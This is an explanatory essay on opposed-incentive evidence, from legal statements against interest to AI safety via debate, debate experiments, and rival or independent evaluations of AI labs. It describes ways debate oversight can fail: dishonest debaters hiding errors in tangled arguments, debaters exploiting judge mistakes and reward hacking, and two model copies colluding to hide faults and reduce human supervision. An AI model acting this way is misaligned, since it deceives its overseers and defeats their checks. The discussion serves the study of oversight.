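A company whose AI judge defers to an earlier approval could replace it with a model that is rewarded for finding faults. A board can do something similar by asking a chief executive's rivals about her. Rivals benefit from criticizing her, so their criticism is weak evidence, but for the same reason their praise can be very strong evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would praise a trustworthy leader with probability 0.3 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.03. His praise has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise a board's confidence that the leader is trustworthy from 50% to 91%. If he criticizes her instead, the ratio is 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, and the board's confidence drops only to 42%. The opposite was true of the generous colleague, whose refusal to praise was stronger evidence than his praise.

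### Statements against interest

American courts have long relied on this idea. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker about it. The US *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception if the speaker is unavailable, perhaps because he has died, and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The damage might be a loss of money or property, or exposure to a lawsuit or prosecution. A New Jersey Courts report quotes the committee behind the federal rule, which assumed that people don't say damaging things about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

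Suppose a bookkeeper tells a friend that she took $5,000 from her employer, and then dies. The employer could use the remark in a lawsuit over the missing money. If she had said that she never took a penny, the exception would not apply, because she would probably have said that whether or not she had taken the money.

The assumption sometimes fails. A prisoner already serving a life sentence might confess to a friend's crime because he has nothing to lose. In criminal cases, the rule therefore requires other circumstances that clearly show a confession is trustworthy, and the court must consider any evidence that supports or undermines the confession.

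People also mix admissions with excuses. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Reginald Harris admitted transporting 19 kilograms of cocaine but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Blaming Williamson might have helped Harris by making him look like a mere courier. A board can divide testimony the same way. If a finance director says he approved false figures because the chief executive told him to, only the admission that he approved them is against his interest.

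### An adviser with the opposite bias

A second adviser who knows exactly what the first knows usually adds no information. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found an exception that depends entirely on what the advisers want. In their model, two experts know the truth perfectly, but each is biased, and the decision-maker knows the direction and size of each bias. One expert speaks, then the other responds, and neither can prove anything. The decision-maker then acts, and the result affects all three.

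The colleague who wanted the board to give the chief executive 10 points more than she deserved could credibly say only whether she was poor or good. Adding a second colleague who also wants a higher score doesn't help. If the first exaggerates by 5 points, the second has no reason to correct him. Krishna and Morgan prove that a decision-maker never gains by consulting two experts with biases in the same direction.

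Now suppose the second colleague wants her score to be 10 points too low. He would gladly expose an exaggeration, and the first colleague knows it. Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting two experts with opposed biases is always better than consulting one. The experts still don't reveal everything if each speaks only once, partly because the critic may complain of exaggeration when there is none. If the supporter can reply, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

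A simplified example with invented rules shows how letting a supporter reply to a critic can help. The supporter names a score for a candidate, and the board adopts it if the critic accepts it. If the critic names a lower score, the supporter can concede, and the board adopts the critic's score. If he stands by his own score instead, the board concludes that the candidate is even better than he said and adds 20 points to his figure. She deserves 60, but the supporter wants her to get 10 points more than she deserves (70), and the critic wants her to get 10 points less (50).

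| Supporter says | Critic says | Score if supporter concedes | Score if he stands firm | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 50 | 50 | 80 | Stands firm, because 80 is closer to 70 |
| 70 (exaggerated) | 60 | 60 | 90 | Concedes, because 60 is closer to 70 |

If the critic challenges an honest score, he gets 80 instead of 60. If the supporter exaggerates, he gains nothing and could lose, because he would also have conceded if the critic had said 55. So the supporter does best to say 60, and the critic does best to accept it. These rules fail near the top of the scale, where the board has no room to add 20 points, and they would also fail if the critic were secretly on the supporter's side.

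Real critics seldom know everything, and boards rarely know exactly how biased a critic is. But in the model, a critic can be useful without knowing anything the supporter doesn't.

### How AI debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI, proposed using opposed incentives to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, they described a procedure with four steps:

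1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short arguments, and each can attack what the other has written.
3. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, decides who won.
4. In training, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

For example, an AI agent reports that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to £5,018,000. Its opponent says the total is £5,000,000. The judge has time to read only one invoice. The opponent asks the agent for separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. The agent's two figures have to add up to £5,018,000, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong total. They split that half again, and after ten rounds they reach a single invoice, which the agent has put at £20,000. The judge reads it, sees that it is for £2,000, and rules for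 the opponent.

If the agent's total had been right, the opponent would have ended up at an invoice that matched the agent's figure, whichever halves it disputed. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would generally be harder than refuting a lie. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, roughly those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, which have short proofs that the judge can check.

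The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. A program given only six randomly chosen pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program was right 88.9% of the time.

### Concessions, agreement and silence

Conceding a point helps the other side, so a debater has little reason to do it unless it expects to lose the point anyway. As an invented example, suppose a debater would concede a true point with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.02. A concession would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise a judge's confidence that the point is true from 50% to 95%.

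Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence if they were never opposed, because neither had an incentive to look for faults. A developer can create that incentive by assigning them opposite sides, but this doesn't help them find faults that neither can recognise. Suppose an opponent would raise a convincing objection to 10% of sound arguments and 80% of faulty ones. Its silence is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely when the argument is sound as when it is faulty. If the opponent shares many of the first debater's blind spots, and so objects to only 30% of faulty arguments, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Many experiments use two copies of one model as debaters, which makes shared blind spots likely. Assigning sides also works only if one of the assigned answers is true.

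The debaters might also have a goal that outweighs winning. If two copies of a model shared the goal of reducing human supervision of AI systems, both could leave out a fault that would alarm the judge. The scoring rule doesn't reward this during training, but developers can't be sure that a trained model has only the goals the rule rewarded.

### What judges learn from debates

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used a reading test in which only the debaters could see the story. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88%, compared with 60%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. But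 it consistently improved on the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on quotations.

People can also learn from debates on questions where nobody has a hidden text. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers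 arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but with two options, 58% is not much better than a coin toss. If a judge is equally reliable whichever option is true, the judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, compared with about 1.9 for the group's. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but the rise from 51% to 58% could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could also be due to chance. In most other settings, the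 AI judges showed no gain comparable to the human judges'.

Debate could make groups of similar AI judges less accurate. When judges were in the minority, those with the right answer abandoned it more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it, even though those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups that mixed different AI judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied code and logic problems that a program could mark. One model proposed an answer, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. For two pairs of models that did not benefit, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic was added, because the judge summarised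 the critic's objections instead of examining the answer.

In the same study, leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique supplied most of the benefit with fewer resources. Rebuttal was needed to get the whole truth in Krishna and Morgan's model because nobody there can prove anything, so only the fear of a reply restrains the critic. By contrast, a judge who can run the code can catch a false objection without hearing a reply.

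Developers can also use debate to train models, and Carro and colleagues describe several recent results. Reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that models trained with debate are less likely to earn high scores by exploiting faults in the grading than models trained on an AI judge's ordinary marks. The researchers list tasks without automatic checks as future work, though supervisors would most need debate for those tasks.

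### Arguments too tangled to refute

The opponent in the invoice example could win by adding up the invoices to see which half was wrong. In human trials of debate, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a tactic that defeats an honest opponent who cannot locate the error. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each looks 99% likely to be right, and the conclusion depends on all of them. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The honest opponent can tell that the argument probably fails, but to win an ordinary debate it has to point to a faulty step. If only one step is wrong and the opponent has to guess which, it has a 1% chance of picking the right one.

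In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way round this. The prover breaks a claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability instead of having to name a faulty one. The prover then picks a step and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that step until they reach a question the judge can answer. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99% and conclude that the claim is only 37% likely. If the prover doesn't know where its own mistake is, it can't reliably find a step where 99% is wrong, so hiding the mistake no longer helps it.

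Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The main assumption is that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps hardly change the probability of the conclusion. Without this assumption, an honest prover with a sound chain of 100 steps could lose, because the opposing estimator could give each step a probability of 99% and lower the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. A claim is much safer if any one of several separate checks would establish it. The proof also requires the judge to answer the small questions at the end of the debate correctly. Nobody knows how many of the claims people care about have stable arguments, and a proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it.

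### When rival laboratories test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, including filters that block dangerous requests. They published their findings that August.

Both companies published results unfavorable to their own models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more false answers.

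Anthropic's praise for o3 is strong evidence because a competitor would normally rather report the opposite. But each company knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which may have made both kinder, as fear of retaliation did on eBay. Each also needed the other's permission to run the tests. Earlier that month, Wired had reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

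The tests covered how the models behaved, and neither company saw how the other trained its models or made safety decisions. But the models were public, so outside researchers could repeat much of the work, and readers did not have to rely entirely on a rival's word.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and does not compete with AI companies. It takes no money from them, though it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company.

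A few days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a smaller METR review under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. The table compares both with the 2025 tests.

| Assessor | What it could see | Who controlled publication | What it might gain or lose |
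|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each other's public models | Each published its own findings | Customers, and a kinder report from the other |
| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing | Future access and free tokens |
| METR, November 2026 | Internal data, a private risk report and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Future access and free tokens |

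The November team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The team did see unreleased models' test scores. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team never asked to try those models.

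METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Scores on a set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast, and other reasonable ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

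Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, a reason that would apply whether or not the evidence was flattering. METR's right to disclose the redactions still matters, because it let METR give readers a table of the subjects on which evidence is missing. The hospital that hired Dr Berry received only a short letter and could not tell what it left out.

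Access also let METR catch something an outsider would have missed. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

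METR acknowledged that it could lose its access by publishing criticism of this kind, so the criticism is partly a statement against interest. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and Anthropic gave METR access afterwards. But an organisation whose mission is to give early warnings may also gain attention and donations by finding something to warn about. METR's agreement that the July risk was low is therefore more persuasive than the same statement from Anthropic.

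Anthropic's own admissions are harder to interpret. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research. His statement could hurt Anthropic because it strengthens the case for regulation, but it could also help, since the company listed its shares that month and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving faster.

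In September, Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, and also that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

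These disclosures help readers judge METR's independence, but they can't replace the missing evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She worries about asking outsiders to verify safety claims before anyone can state them clearly. Accountants can audit a company's books against accepted rules, but METR had to decide for itself how to measure acceleration, so a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust its methods as well as its honesty.

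### Rivals who exaggerate, and rivals who agree

Anyone who relies on critics has to allow for exaggeration. A competitor can describe a harmless quirk as a danger, or test a hundred behaviours and publish the worst. The best protection is to ask for claims that others can check. If a rival publishes the exact requests that made a model misbehave, the developer can rerun them, and the rival will look foolish if they prove nothing. A listener should change her mind very little if the rival says only that the model seems unsafe, because nobody can check that claim in the same way.

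A shared interest is harder to correct for, because rivals can still be united on some questions, as the six cement producers were when they agreed on a price. Anthropic and OpenAI compete over whose models are safer, so each has a reason to expose the other's failures. But both would lose if governments decided that no such model was safe enough to sell, or that companies should not test their own models. On those questions, they resemble Krishna and Morgan's two experts with the same bias, and a regulator who has heard from one may learn nothing from the other.

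A regulator therefore needs some critics who would gain if the whole industry looked worse. Insurers would have to pay for accidents, and lawyers for injured customers earn more by proving fault. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, now have a reason to investigate Anthropic too. But they can also profit from a false alarm if they close their positions before anyone disproves it, so the regulator should ask them for documents.
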